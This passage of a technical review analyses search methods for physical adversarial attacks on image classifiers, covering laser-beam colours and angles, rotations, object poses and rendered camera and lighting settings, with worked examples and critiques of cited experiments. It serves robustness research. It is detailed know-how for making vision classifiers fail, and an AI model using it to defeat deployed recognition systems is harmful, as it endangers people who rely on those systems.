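| 200 | 5 | 40% | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 50 | 20 | 4% | 56% |

Most successful runs succeed within 200 queries, so later queries mostly go to stalled runs. A limit below 100 queries cuts off too many runs that are still improving. The best limit depends on the classifier and the parameter space, so finding it takes a small pilot test on separate photographs. During the search, a no-improvement rule can end stalled runs early and leave their remaining queries for new runs.

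The ablation by Duan and colleagues does not answer this question, because each additional run also added queries. Their success rate rose from 72.8% with one run to 95.1% with 200, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of restarting from the benefit of a larger query budget. The calculation above also assumes that the runs don't affect each other, which would be false if a later run had to beat the best result of an earlier one.

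### Confirming a result under noise

So far, a given θ has always produced the same confidence. With a real camera, or with random noise added to the image, repeated evaluations of the same θ differ, and a single label change that happens by chance can stop the search. Suppose every candidate changes the label in only 2% of evaluations. If a search tests 100 candidates once each, the probability that it sees at least one changed label and reports a success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

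The remedy is to evaluate the candidate again on fresh samples before stopping, and to require, for example, at least 8 wrong labels out of 10. A candidate with a 2% failure rate would almost never pass, while one with a 90% failure rate would pass about 93% of the time. The reading that triggered the check must not count towards the ten, because the search selected the candidate for that reading. A candidate with a 50% failure rate has a 5.5% chance of passing, so if many candidates go through the check, some mediocre ones will pass by luck. The experimenter should therefore measure the final failure rate on another set of samples.

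A lucky low reading can also make a search stall. If a beam with a true average confidence of 0.50 scores 0.30, the search stores 0.30 as its best score and will probably reject later beams that average 0.40. A no-improvement rule then ends the run even though better candidates were available. Re-evaluating the current best beam from time to time corrects the stored score.

Repeating the query doesn't help when the irregularity comes from the computation. Kolda and colleagues show a simulation whose output has many tiny bumps from numerical error, and the same input can return the same misleading value every time. Direct search copes well with such bumps while its steps are large relative to them. Once the steps are as small as the bumps, comparisons mostly reflect numerical error, so the tolerance should be set to stop the search before then. To confirm a candidate in this case, one has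 to test nearby parameter values.

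## Why local search gets stuck

A local search stalls when none of the moves it tries lowers the confidence. This happens at local optima, but also at points where a shorter step, or a step in two parameters at once, would lower it. Flat regions, sudden jumps in the picture and the bounds on the parameters can also stop a search. Each cause has a different remedy, and the number of failed runs alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

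### Parameters that have to change together

The best colour for a laser beam can depend on its angle, and the best intercept depends on the angle too. On a picture 400 pixels wide, turning the beam from 10° to 20° moves it by about 38 pixels at the middle column. To keep the beam on the object, the search would have to lower the intercept by about 38 pixels in the same step.

An invented confidence function of two parameters, a and b, shows how a search that changes one parameter at a time copes with this:

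c(a, b) = 0.30 + [4(a − b)² + (a + b)²/4] / 20

The first term rises steeply when a and b differ. The second rises slowly as both move away from zero, so the low values lie in a narrow valley along the line a = b. Suppose the search has reached (2, 2).

| Move from (2, 2) | New point | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 2) | 0.50 |
| one parameter up by 1 | (3, 2) or (2, 3) | 0.81 |
| one parameter down by 1 | (1, 2) or (2, 1) | 0.61 |
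| one parameter down by 0.4 | (1.6, 2) or (2, 1.6) | 0.494 |
| both down by 1 | (1, 1) | 0.35 |
| both down by 2 | (0, 0) | 0.30 |

Every unit step in one parameter from (2, 2) raises the confidence, so a search limited to those steps stops there, at 0.50. The function is convex (bowl-shaped), so its only minimum is at (0, 0). At (2, 2) it still slopes by 0.1 per unit in each parameter, so that point is not a local optimum. A stall therefore doesn't prove that the search has found one.

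Lowering one parameter by s changes the confidence by (4.25s² − 2s)/20, which is negative for any s below about 0.47. A search that halves its step twice, to 0.25, would start moving again, but slowly. Even if it alternated between a and b and chose the best value each time, it would need seven moves to get below 0.35, a level that one joint step reaches. The first of those moves lowers the confidence by only 0.012, so a rule that stops a run when improvements are small could easily end the search too early.

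Shorter steps don't always help. In Kolda and colleagues' example of a function with a sharp crease, changing one parameter at a time fails at every step length, and only changing parameters together works.

### More than one basin

A true local optimum needs only one parameter. Let θ be an angle between 0° and 60°, and let the confidence be the smaller of

0.40 + (θ − 10)²/1000 and 0.15 + (θ − 40)²/1000

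This invented function has two basins, one with its lowest point at 10° (confidence 0.40) and one at 40° (confidence 0.15). They meet at a ridge at about 20.8°, where the confidence is 0.52. From 10°, small steps in either direction raise the confidence, so trying more of them doesn't help. The slope there is zero, so a gradient method stops too. A greedy search can escape only with a single step of at least 14.2°, which takes it over the ridge to a point where the confidence is no higher than 0.40. Otherwise it has to restart from another angle, and about 65% of random starting angles lie in the deeper basin.

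Shortening the steps rescues the search at (2, 2) and does nothing at 10°. Lengthening them does the reverse.

### Flat regions

Fischer and Ritschel (2022), in *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing*, give an example of a flat region. The task is to turn a rendered mug until it matches a reference picture with the handle on the right. While the handle is hidden behind the cup, a small turn in either direction leaves the picture unchanged, so the mismatch stays the same and its gradient is zero. Their objective compares pictures without a classifier, but a classifier's confidence would be flat there too, because it gives identical pictures identical scores.

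The laser beam can produce the same effect. White pixels stay white under any beam, so every wavelength gives the same picture on a pure white background. For some objects, changing certain parameters also makes little difference. When Alcorn and colleagues drew random poses of three soccer balls, Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% or 5% of the poses, far fewer than for the objects in their main experiment. Turning a ball changes its picture very little, so the three rotation parameters, out of six pose parameters, probably have hardly any slope.

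Fischer and Ritschel remove the flat region by replacing the picture at each setting with a weighted average of pictures at nearby settings. The weights follow a bell curve and never reach zero, so rotations that show the handle contribute even when the cup hides it at the current setting. The averaged objective then slopes towards those rotations. The average starts wide and narrows during the search. For a classifier, it would make more sense to average the confidence than the pictures, because an averaged picture shows a blurred handle that no camera would record.

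### Saturation

A search can also face a nearly flat objective when the picture itself changes a great deal. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into the final scores. If θ is one parameter, the slope of the confidence is

df_y/dθ = f_y(1 − f_y) · g

where g is the slope of the correct class's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits' slopes, with each class weighted by its confidence. The factor f_y(1 − f_y) is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at 0.999. With the same g, plain gradient descent on the confidence takes a step 250 times shorter at 0.999 than at 0.5. It may barely move during its whole budget, although the logits are changing at a normal rate.

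Maximising the cross-entropy loss, −log f_y, doesn't solve this, because the factor is then 1 − f_y, which is also 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999. A targeted search avoids the problem at the start, because it minimises −log f_t, where t is the target class, and its factor, 1 − f_t, is close to 1 as long as the target is unlikely. Alcorn and colleagues use this objective, so the classifier's initial certainty should not have slowed their gradient runs. Another remedy is to use the difference between two logits as the objective, because its gradient does not contain the vanishing factor. A searcher who receives only the confidences can still compute this difference for classes y and k, because it equals log f_y − log f_k.

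Greedy search suffers much less because it only compares values, so it accepts a fall from 0.9990 to 0.9985 as readily as one from 0.9 to 0.5. It can still get stuck when confidences round to exactly 1, which happens in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic once the correct logit leads its nearest rival by about 17. Every candidate then ties. A stopping rule with a minimum decrease can also end the search while it is still making progress. If the minimum is 0.001, a fall in confidence from 0.9999 to 0.9990 is too small to count, even though in a two-class model the lead in logits has shrunk by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9.

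### Jumps and bounds

Rendered pictures can change abruptly when the scene changes smoothly. *Differentiable Rendering with Perturbed Optimizers* (Le Lidec, Laptev and colleagues, 2021) traces this to two discrete decisions. A standard renderer, which builds objects out of triangles, decides whether the centre of each pixel lies inside each triangle and, where triangles overlap, which one is nearest to the camera. Moving an object slightly usually changes neither decision, but at certain positions it changes one of them. The derivative of each decision is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so a gradient computed through them misses the effect of a surface coming into view.

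Le Lidec and colleagues add random noise to the inputs of both decisions and average the results, which makes every derivative nonzero. A method that compares values needs no derivatives and can step across a jump. Such a method gets stuck only if the jump goes up and the method's steps are too short to reach lower values beyond it.

Local search can also stall when a bound separates nearly identical settings. The laser beam's angle is bounded at 0° and 180°, which describe the same line, so beams at 2° and 178° with the same intercept are only 4° apart. But a search that clips angles to this range has to travel through the 176° between them. Alcorn and colleagues avoid this problem by storing each rotation as a cosine and a sine, so that 0° and 360° are the same point. Their gradient search therefore has nine variables instead of the six needed to describe a pose.

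A run that stops at a bound may have reached the lowest confidence the bounds allow, rather than stalled. In the two-parameter example, if b cannot go below 1, that minimum is about 0.347, at a = 0.88 and b = 1.

### Measured landscapes

Published plots show which of these difficulties occur with real classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and horizontal shift for a few random images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. Their search maximises the loss, so it can get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is low. The plots contain many such maxima. The MNIST plots have fewer, but they have large flat regions.

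These hills must come mostly from the classifier. The search only rotates and shifts a photograph, so it cannot reveal hidden surfaces, and it blends neighbouring pixels so that the picture changes continuously. Saturation may explain part of the flatness on MNIST, where the classifier has 99.3% accuracy and probably classifies most digits with very high confidence, but nobody seems to have tested this.

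The plots are slices that vary two of the three parameters. Some of the apparent local maxima may not be real, because changing the third parameter, the vertical shift, may lead to higher values. A true local maximum will still be a local maximum in every slice that passes through it.

For 50 random ImageNet images, Engstrom and colleagues also marked which rotation angles cause a misclassification. The marked angles often form separate groups with correctly labelled angles between them. In those cases, the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival is negative in each group and positive in between, so it has at least two basins. A search can succeed in either basin because both contain misclassified angles. A search gets stuck in a basin whose lowest point still has the correct label, and the low hills in the loss plots are better evidence for basins of that kind.

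Their accuracy figures also show that the parameters interact. On MNIST, the standard classifier's accuracy is 71.0% under a grid search over rotations alone, 89.8% over shifts alone, and 26.0% over both together. At least 60.8% of the digits must therefore be classified correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone in the grid, but only 26.0% are classified correctly under every combination. So at least 34.8% of the digits are misclassified only when rotation and shift change together. A search that changes one parameter at a time may still find these failures, provided the first change lowers the classifier's confidence.

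In the pose landscape of Alcorn and colleagues, by contrast, the correct poses form small islands. For the median object, the classifier correctly labelled 3.09% of three million random poses, and the share ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella. In one slice, where the object's position and yaw stay fixed while its pitch and roll vary, 83% of the sampled poses fooled the classifier for all 15 vehicles tested. When they started from a correctly labelled pose and redrew only the pitch, the label was wrong 83% of the time for the median object, compared with 42% for a horizontal shift.

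An untargeted search should rarely stall here. It starts in a region where the classifier is confidently correct, with failures all around it, so almost any long step succeeds. A targeted search is much harder because it needs one particular wrong label, and the failures are split among hundreds. Alcorn and colleagues call this landscape highly non-convex and test it with targeted searches, so their results are a poor guide to how often an untargeted search gets stuck.

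Madan and colleagues plotted the misclassified images by camera position, the point the camera faces, its upward direction and its field of view, and found no clear pattern in any of the plots. The plots therefore don't show which part of the range to search first, even though a failure is often close by. The pose study probably found something different because Inception-v3 was trained on photographs, which mostly show objects in ordinary poses, while these classifiers were trained on the whole range of views. The plots were also judged only by eye, and each showed one camera property at a time. A combination such as a low camera with a light behind the object could cause many errors without standing out in any of them.

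### Do fewer dimensions make it worse?

Gradient search often fails over a few physical parameters, though it usually succeeds over pixels. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having few dimensions "seems to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle". Madan and colleagues also attribute gradient descent's trouble in their rendered scenes to low dimensionality.

A simple calculation suggests why local search might get stuck more often with fewer parameters, but it proves little because it assumes that curvatures in different directions are independent, which is not true of a real classifier. Where the slope is zero, a function can curve up or down along each independent direction, and the point is a local minimum only if it curves up along all of them. If each direction were a separate coin toss, the chance of a local minimum would be 1 in 8 with three parameters and practically zero with the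 3,072 values of a small colour picture, because the extra dimensions would give the search more directions in which to keep descending.

The direct evidence is also limited. Engstrom and colleagues plotted only the spatial parameters and took the comparison with pixels from earlier work, which found local maxima with similar values. Pixel space therefore has local maxima too, but a search does nearly as well whichever one it reaches. Madan and colleagues mention that gradient search needs more than 60 dimensions, but they take this from Gilmer and colleagues' study of simple artificial data, where changing the dimension also changes the data and the classifier.

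Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, offer an explanation that needs no local optima. They ran gradient attacks on pixels but let each attack change only a random subset of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture. The success rate fell substantially only when the subset was smaller than about a tenth of the total. When the limit applies to each value separately, success depends almost entirely on the product

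ε · (dim V / dim X)

where ε is the largest permitted change to a value, dim V is the number of values the attack may change, and dim X is the total. A linear classifier would behave in the same way. If its score is a weighted sum of colour values, the best attack moves each available value by ε in the harmful direction, and the total effect grows with the number of values. A linear function has no false optima, yet an attack on it weakens as the dimension falls. With only three values available, matching a change of 1/255 in every value would take a change of about 197 times the full brightness range.

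This may explain why the space searched by a low-dimensional attack sometimes contains no adversarial examples. But Engstrom and colleagues report that a gradient search over rotations misses failures that a grid search finds in the same three-parameter space. A lack of adversarial examples cannot explain that result, because the failures exist. Each rotation also moves nearly every pixel, unlike a change to three colour values.

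Local search may also get stuck because the permitted range is large. A pixel attack stays close to the original picture, where the classifier may be nearly linear, while a 30° rotation goes far beyond that neighbourhood. A long enough path through pixel space might have just as many hills and valleys.

Describing a pose with more rotations does not remove local optima. Alcorn and colleagues described an object's orientation with up to 50 successive rotations, followed by a single shift. With more rotations, their differentiable-renderer search hit its target more often and in fewer steps, which appears to support the low-dimension explanation. But 50 successive rotations still amount to one rotation, and a small change in any of them changes the pose only slightly, so a pose that no nearby pose improves on is still a local optimum in the larger space.

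The benefit may have come from longer steps instead. If all 50 rotations share an axis, each receives the same gradient and their changes add up, so the object turns 50 times as far per step. That is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 50.

There is good evidence that searches over a few physical parameters can get stuck, but the idea that they get stuck because there are so few parameters is still a conjecture. A proper test would keep the classifier and images fixed, add parameters one at a time, and check each parameter space for failures independently of the gradient search.

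### Diagnosing a stalled run

The first step is to check that the run really failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that many attack programs return the last point they reached, even if an earlier point was misclassified. This fault affects a standard gradient attack in four widely used Python libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Keeping the best point from the whole run fixes it.

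To check whether a run had finished improving, Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and divide the improvement in the last ten steps by the improvement in the whole run. If the result is at least 1%, they recommend more steps or a larger step size. For example, a run whose best loss falls from 0.90 to 0.40, with 0.06 of that drop in the last ten steps, scores 12% and needs more steps.

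When a search stops making progress, a few extra queries from the final point can help distinguish between several causes. Halving the step tests whether the old one was too long, and moving two or more parameters together tests for coupling. If each parameter can increase, decrease or stay the same, there are 8 possible moves with two parameters, 26 with three and 728 with six, excluding the one that changes nothing. In larger spaces, trying a random sample of joint moves takes fewer queries than trying them all. If a much longer step helps when short ones don't, the search was probably in a shallow basin.

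Sampling random points very close to the final one helps identify flat and irregular regions. Pintor and colleagues draw 100 of them and flag the case if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. High variation suggests noise or jumps. If the confidence doesn't vary at all, either the picture is unchanged or the classifier is saturated, and comparing the pictures and then the logits shows which.

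A two-parameter slice shows more than a one-parameter slice. A grid of 21 values for each parameter takes 441 queries, and a search with five parameters has ten possible pairs. Pintor and colleagues draw one axis of such slices from the start of the search to its end, so that the slice shows the region the search crossed.

Restarts provide evidence about the whole range. The final confidence alone isn't enough, so the program should store the final parameters as well.

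| Final confidences | Final parameters | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| a few distinct levels | one cluster per level | several basins |
| all about equal | scattered | flat region |
| all about equal | one cluster | a single basin, or a shared bound |
| widely spread | scattered | unsuitable steps, short runs or many basins |

In the one-parameter example, 20 random starts would end with about 13 runs near 40°, at a confidence of 0.15, and 7 near 10°, at 0.40. In the two-parameter example, searches with unit steps would stop at different points along the valley, with different confidences. These points could look like separate basins, but all the searches would start moving again with a shorter step.

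Pintor and colleagues also rerun a failed pixel attack with no limit on the change. The attack can then turn the image into a picture of any class, so misclassifications exist, and if it fails again, the problem must be in the search. The test is weaker for physical parameters because no rotation turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so a misclassification may not exist even without bounds. Widening the bounds is still informative, because if the search leaves the original range and returns to a misclassification inside it, the original bounds were blocking its path.

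## Random sampling, grids and restarts

Random sampling and grid search cannot get stuck at a local optimum, because neither uses earlier results to choose the next candidate. Their chance of success depends mainly on how much of the permitted range makes the classifier fail. The same reasoning applies to restarts, and it raises doubts about how much the laser-beam search gained from its greedy steps.

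### How many draws it takes

Suppose a share p of the permitted range causes a misclassification. One random draw misses that share with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one hits is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95% chance, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Failing share p | Draws for a 95% chance |
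|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The shape of the failing region doesn't affect the chance that a random sample hits it, so a hundred scattered slivers are as easy to hit as one block of the same total size.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula either, although it can change p. If a failure requires every parameter to lie in one particular tenth of its range, p is 0.1% with three parameters and one in ten billion with ten. But extra parameters can also create new failures. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tested classifiers of handwritten digits on ten random transformations of each image and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled all ten versions correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 27.19% with a rotation and two shifts, and to 0.16% when a shear and two scale factors were added. An accuracy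 of 0.16% over ten draws means that, on average, at least 47% of single draws caused an error.

The share p also depends on how the program draws the parameters. Alcorn and colleagues drew an object's yaw, pitch and roll uniformly between 0° and 360°, which makes orientations with a pitch near 90° more likely than others. The median object was misclassified in about 97% of these draws. With a share that large, an untargeted search is hardly necessary, since two random poses would both get the correct label only about once in a thousand attempts.

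### Images of unequal difficulty

In the method Engstrom and colleagues call worst-of-k, the attacker draws k random parameter vectors and keeps the one that gives the model the highest loss. Because the model may still classify that candidate correctly, Barbany Mayor ranks every misclassified candidate above every correctly classified one and uses the loss only to order candidates within each group.

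The formula holds for a single image, and applying it to the average over a test set gives far too optimistic predictions. The table compares the accuracies Engstrom and colleagues measured for standard classifiers with the accuracy predicted after ten draws if all initially correct images were equally difficult. The prediction ignores the few images that a random transformation corrects.

| | Unchanged images | One random draw | Worst of 10, predicted | Worst of 10, measured |
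|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 58.7% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 1.4% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 12.4% | 47.8% |

The draws were independent, so the gap must come from differences in difficulty between images. For a given average failure rate, such differences always lower the success rate of repeated draws. Suppose half the images fail on 20% of draws and the other half never fail, so the average failure rate is 10%. If every image failed at that average rate, ten draws would produce at least one failure on 65% of the images. With the unequal rates, ten draws do so on only 45%, and no number of draws can raise this above 50%.

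In the grid results of Engstrom and colleagues, most images failed at only a few grid points, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more. Ten random draws from the grid would find a failure at least 89% of the time for an image in that minority, but only about 1.3% of the time for an image that fails at just one of the 775 points.

### What a grid costs and what it misses

A grid with m values for each of d parameters has m^d points. Engstrom and colleagues used five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations, so their grid had 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points, a geometric average of about 9.2 values per parameter. At the same density, ten parameters would need about 4.3 billion points, and a classifier that processes 1,000 images a second would take about 50 days to test them all on one photograph. A coarser grid also grows quickly as parameters are added. The smallest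 rendered scene of Madan and colleagues has 21 parameters, and even two values for each would give 2.1 million points, all at the corners of the range.

With few parameters, a grid is guaranteed to hit any box-shaped failing region above a certain size, whereas random sampling can miss it. On ImageNet, neighbouring grid points are 2° apart in rotation and 12 pixels apart in each shift, assuming the grid includes both limits of each range. Any box at least that wide in each parameter contains a grid point. A box of exactly that size fills 1/480 of the range, so 775 random draws would hit it about 80% of the time.

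Smaller regions can fall between the grid points. If a classifier fails only between 10.3° and 11.7°, a grid with points at 10° and 12° misses the failure. For a box half as wide in every parameter, placed at random away from the limits, the grid's chance of hitting it drops to one in eight, while 775 random draws have an 18% chance. The grid does worse here because many of its points lie on the limits of the range. Those points may be worthwhile in practice, since Barbany Mayor reports that the most damaging transformations usually lie near the extremes.

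A grid also repeats the same few values of each parameter. Suppose an image fails whenever the horizontal shift is between 14 and 22 pixels, whatever the other two parameters are. The grid only includes horizontal shifts of −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels, so all 775 points miss this band. Each random draw has a one in six chance of landing in it, so ten draws have an 84% chance of hitting it at least once.

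*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) checks how much the standard grid misses. It repeats some of its tests with a finer grid of 7,500 points, using ten values for each shift and 75 for rotation. These tests covered three training methods on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy was 0.38 to 2.45 percentage points lower than with the standard grid.

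Yang and colleagues call these reductions minor and kept the smaller grid to save computation. That seems reasonable for comparing training methods, but the smaller grid's misses are not negligible. On CIFAR-100, one model's accuracy fell from 35.93% to 33.62%, so more than 6% of the images that passed the coarse grid failed on the finer one. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the finer grid doesn't contain the coarse one. Its ten evenly spaced shifts include both limits but not zero, so an image that fails only at a coarse point would count as correct in the finer test.

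All nine models had trained on worst-of-10 transformations, so the check doesn't show how much the grid misses on an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 it can't miss much, because the ordinary classifier kept only 9.52% accuracy on the coarse grid. It could miss more on ImageNet, where the ordinary classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested kept 31.4% accuracy on a grid with shifts 12 pixels apart.

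The pattern across training methods fits the idea that the coarse grid misses narrow regions. The largest reduction on each dataset came from models trained on a mixture of original and transformed images, with no penalty for giving the two versions different outputs. The other models trained either on transformed images alone or on the same mixture with such a penalty. Yang and colleagues also plotted the failing rotation angles for 100 CIFAR-10 images, which were more fragmented for the mixture without the penalty than for the other two methods. Fragments tend to be narrow, so more of them fit between grid points.

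### Restricting the range of random draws

Alcorn and colleagues combined grid and random sampling. In early random searches, they noticed that an object's depth, which determines how large it looks, strongly influenced the classifier's predictions. They therefore spread their samples evenly over depth and sampled the other five pose parameters at random.

1. Choose 30 evenly spaced depths and draw 10 random poses at each, for 300 queries in total.
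2. Record the highest probability of the target label at each depth.
3. Take the best two depths as the limits of a new range.
4. Draw further random poses with depths inside that range.

If the best two depths are neighbours, the new range is 1/29 of the old one, and the draws in it are 29 times as dense. If one is close to the camera and the other far away, the new range is nearly as wide as the old one, so the restriction helps little. Restricting the range can also exclude the target. If 5% of poses at some depth produce the target label, there is a 60% chance that all ten samples at that depth miss it. The depth can then rank among the best two only if one of those samples still gives the target a fairly high probability.

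In the targeted test, the restricted search made 100 further draws and reached the target label in 78% of trials for the median object-target pair. The test favoured random sampling, because the targets were the 50 wrong labels that an earlier random search had found most often for each object. The rate for an arbitrary wrong label would presumably be much lower. Alcorn and colleagues did not include unrestricted sampling in this test, so it is unclear how much the restriction helped. A fair comparison would give the unrestricted search 400 queries, because the restricted search used 300 to choose the depths before making its 100 draws.

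### Restarting the laser-beam search

A restarted local search also uses random sampling, to choose its starting points. A run can succeed from a start where the model does not fail, so its success probability q can be much larger than p, the chance that a single random draw succeeds. But each run uses more than one query. A run of c queries is worthwhile only if q is greater than 1 − (1 − p)^c, the chance that at least one of c independent draws succeeds. With p = 1% and c = 100, this chance is 63%, so random sampling would do better than a local search that succeeds in half its runs.

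Duan and colleagues tested their greedy search, which changes one beam parameter at a time, on 1,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. It succeeded on 95.1% of them, with an average of 834 queries. They also varied the number of runs and list 20 among the values they tried, but give no result for it.

| Runs allowed | Success rate | Images left | Implied success per additional run |
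|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8% | 27.2% | – |
| 50 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The last column shows the success rate per run that would explain the change from the row above if the rows were one continuing experiment on the same images and the remaining images were all equally difficult.

If every run had an independent 72.8% chance of succeeding on each image, two runs would succeed on 1 − 0.272² = 92.6% of images, and three on 98.0%. The real search needed about 100 runs to reach 92.2%. After the first run, the success rate per run on the remaining images fell to about 2%, and then to roughly half a percent.

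Differences in how easily images can be attacked could explain all of this. Suppose every run succeeds on 71% of images, one run in ten on another 13%, one run in a hundred on another 13%, and no run on the remaining 3%. Independent runs would then give success rates of 72.4%, 89.1%, 92.2% and 95.3%, within about half a point of the published figures. The four groups are invented, and other mixtures would fit too, but the rotation results also show large differences between images.

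The runs may also have affected one another, because the printed algorithm carries the best score so far into every later run. If so, each restart would test little more than one new random beam. Most of the rise from 72.8% to 95.1% would then have come from random sampling, and the greedy steps in later runs would mainly have used up queries. Duan and colleagues conclude that more restarts find better beam parameters, which is true under either explanation.

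The published success rates can't show which of the two explanations is right, but running the same 50 attempts as separate programs that share no record could. If the success rate stayed near 89.6%, the images would account for the slow rise, whereas a much higher rate would mean the shared record was hindering the later runs.

### Beams without a search

Duan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much searching is needed. They compared four wavelengths by adding the same beam to every image and changing only its colour.

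| Wavelength | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 380 nm | 34.0% |
| 480 nm | 48.0% |
| 580 nm | 58.9% |
| 680 nm | 44.1% |

A single fixed beam succeeded on at most 58.9% of images, compared with 72.8% for one run of the greedy search. The 14-point difference is only a rough guide because the two methods were tested on different images. Duan and colleagues tested the fixed beams on 1,000 randomly collected images and don't say whether the classifier labelled all of them correctly beforehand. ResNet-50 is 78.19% accurate on unaltered images, so some of the successes may have been images it already misclassified. If all the original errors counted as successes, the rate among initially correct images would be about 47%. Duan and colleagues also picked the fixed beam's position and width after extensive experiments, so it was not an arbitrary choice.

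Trying all four beams would take four queries per image and succeed on at least 58.9% of images. If misclassifications at different wavelengths were independent, the success rate would be 92%. It is probably well below that, because an image misclassified under one colour is likely to be misclassified under others. The exact figure is the share of images misclassified under at least one beam, but the paper reports only a separate rate for each beam.

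The study lacks a control with pure random sampling. This control would draw beams from the same bounds, test them on the same 1,000 images and stop at the first wrong label. Each image should have the same maximum number of queries under both methods. Matching the average of 834 queries isn't enough, because that average may leave out failed attacks.

Random sampling could be competitive with the greedy search. If all images were equally difficult, 834 random beams would match the 95.1% success rate as long as 0.36% of beams fooled the classifier. But images vary in difficulty, so the share of beams that fool the classifier could be much smaller for the hardest ones, and the greedy steps may be worthwhile on those. Without a random-sampling control, we can't tell how much of the 95.1% is due to the greedy search and how much to the number of beams it tried.

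Barbany Mayor ran a comparison of this kind on handwritten digits, with rotations and shifts instead of beams. It compared worst-of-10 random sampling with a local search that takes a random step from its best point so far and keeps the result if it is no worse. With ten evaluations each, random sampling reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 27.19% and the local search reduced it to 37.61%. Increasing the local search to 100 evaluations did not improve its result, which was 37.87%.

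An error in the program is as plausible a cause of this stall as a local optimum. The local search started from the untransformed image and drew its steps from a bell curve, and Barbany Mayor suggests that it rarely reached the edges of the range, where the worst transformations tend to be. But its steps were long. With each parameter scaled to run from −1 to 1, their standard deviation started at 0.75, and a reset rule kept it above about 0.45. Another 90 steps of that size should have found at least some new failures.

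## Evolutionary and distribution-based search

Random sampling ignores the results of earlier queries, and greedy search uses only its best point so far. Evolutionary methods test a group of candidates, called a population, and use the better ones to choose the next group. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a widely used version for continuous parameters. Unlike a search that changes one parameter at a time, it can learn which parameters have to change together.

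### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. The mean is the current estimate of the best setting, and the covariance matrix describes how widely each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. Each round, or generation, has four steps.

1. Draw a fixed number of candidates from the Gaussian.
2. Query the classifier on each one and rank them by confidence, lowest first.
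3. Move the mean to the average of the better candidates.
4. Reshape the covariance so that steps like those of the better candidates become more likely.

The earlier two-parameter function, c(a, b) = 0.30 + [4(a − b)² + (a + b)²/4] / 20, has a narrow valley along a = b. A search that changes one parameter at a time in unit steps stops at (2, 2), where the confidence is 0.50. Suppose CMA-ES starts there with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter and no correlation between them. It draws six candidates (invented for this example) and keeps the best three.

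| Step from (2, 2) | Candidate | Confidence | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.0) | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.35 | yes |
| (−0.6, −0.9) | (1.4, 1.1) | 0.40 | yes |
| (+0.3, +0.1) | (2.3, 2.1) | 0.55 | yes |
| (+0.9, +1.1) | (2.9, 3.1) | 0.76 | no |
| (−0.8, +0.6) | (1.2, 2.6) | 0.87 | no |
| (+0.7, −0.9) | (2.7, 1.1) | 0.99 | no |

The three kept steps average (−0.5, −0.6), so the mean moves to (1.5, 1.4), where the confidence is 0.41. The third candidate is worse than the starting point, but CMA-ES keeps it because it compares candidates only with one another.

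To update the covariance, the method averages the squares and products of the entries in the kept steps. The squares average 0.63 for a and 0.61 for b, and the products average 0.59, which is positive because every kept step moves both parameters in the same direction. If the new covariance matrix is the mean of the old one and these averages, a and b have a correlation of about 0.36. The next population then has a standard deviation of 1.05 along the valley and 0.72 across it, so more of its candidates will change a and b together.

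The method measures the kept steps from the old mean. If it measured them from the new mean, they would look tightly clustered, and the search would narrow in the direction where it was making progress.

Real implementations replace much less than half of the matrix at a time. They also give better candidates more weight and adjust the overall step size, usually increasing it when the mean keeps moving in the same direction.

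CMA-ES only needs a ranking of candidates, so a person can supply it instead of a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had people choose the candidates that looked most like the original picture. Their program changed pixels and used only the classifier's labels, not its scores. It needed at most 20 candidates per generation and 200 generations, and about ten questions to a person were enough to find a misclassified picture.

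### CMA-Search on rendered objects

Madan and colleagues used CMA-ES to search the camera and light settings of rendered scenes. They rendered 40 models from each of 11 categories in ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. Every object had the same plain material and the background never changed, so the classifiers could not rely on texture or surroundings. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly labelled image and uses its settings as the initial mean of the search distribution.

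The table gives each classifier's accuracy on new images of the objects it was trained on, followed by the share of correctly labelled images for which the search found a failure. The average change is a percentage of the parameter range and covers only successful searches.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Camera: success | Camera: change | Light: success | Light: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
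| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
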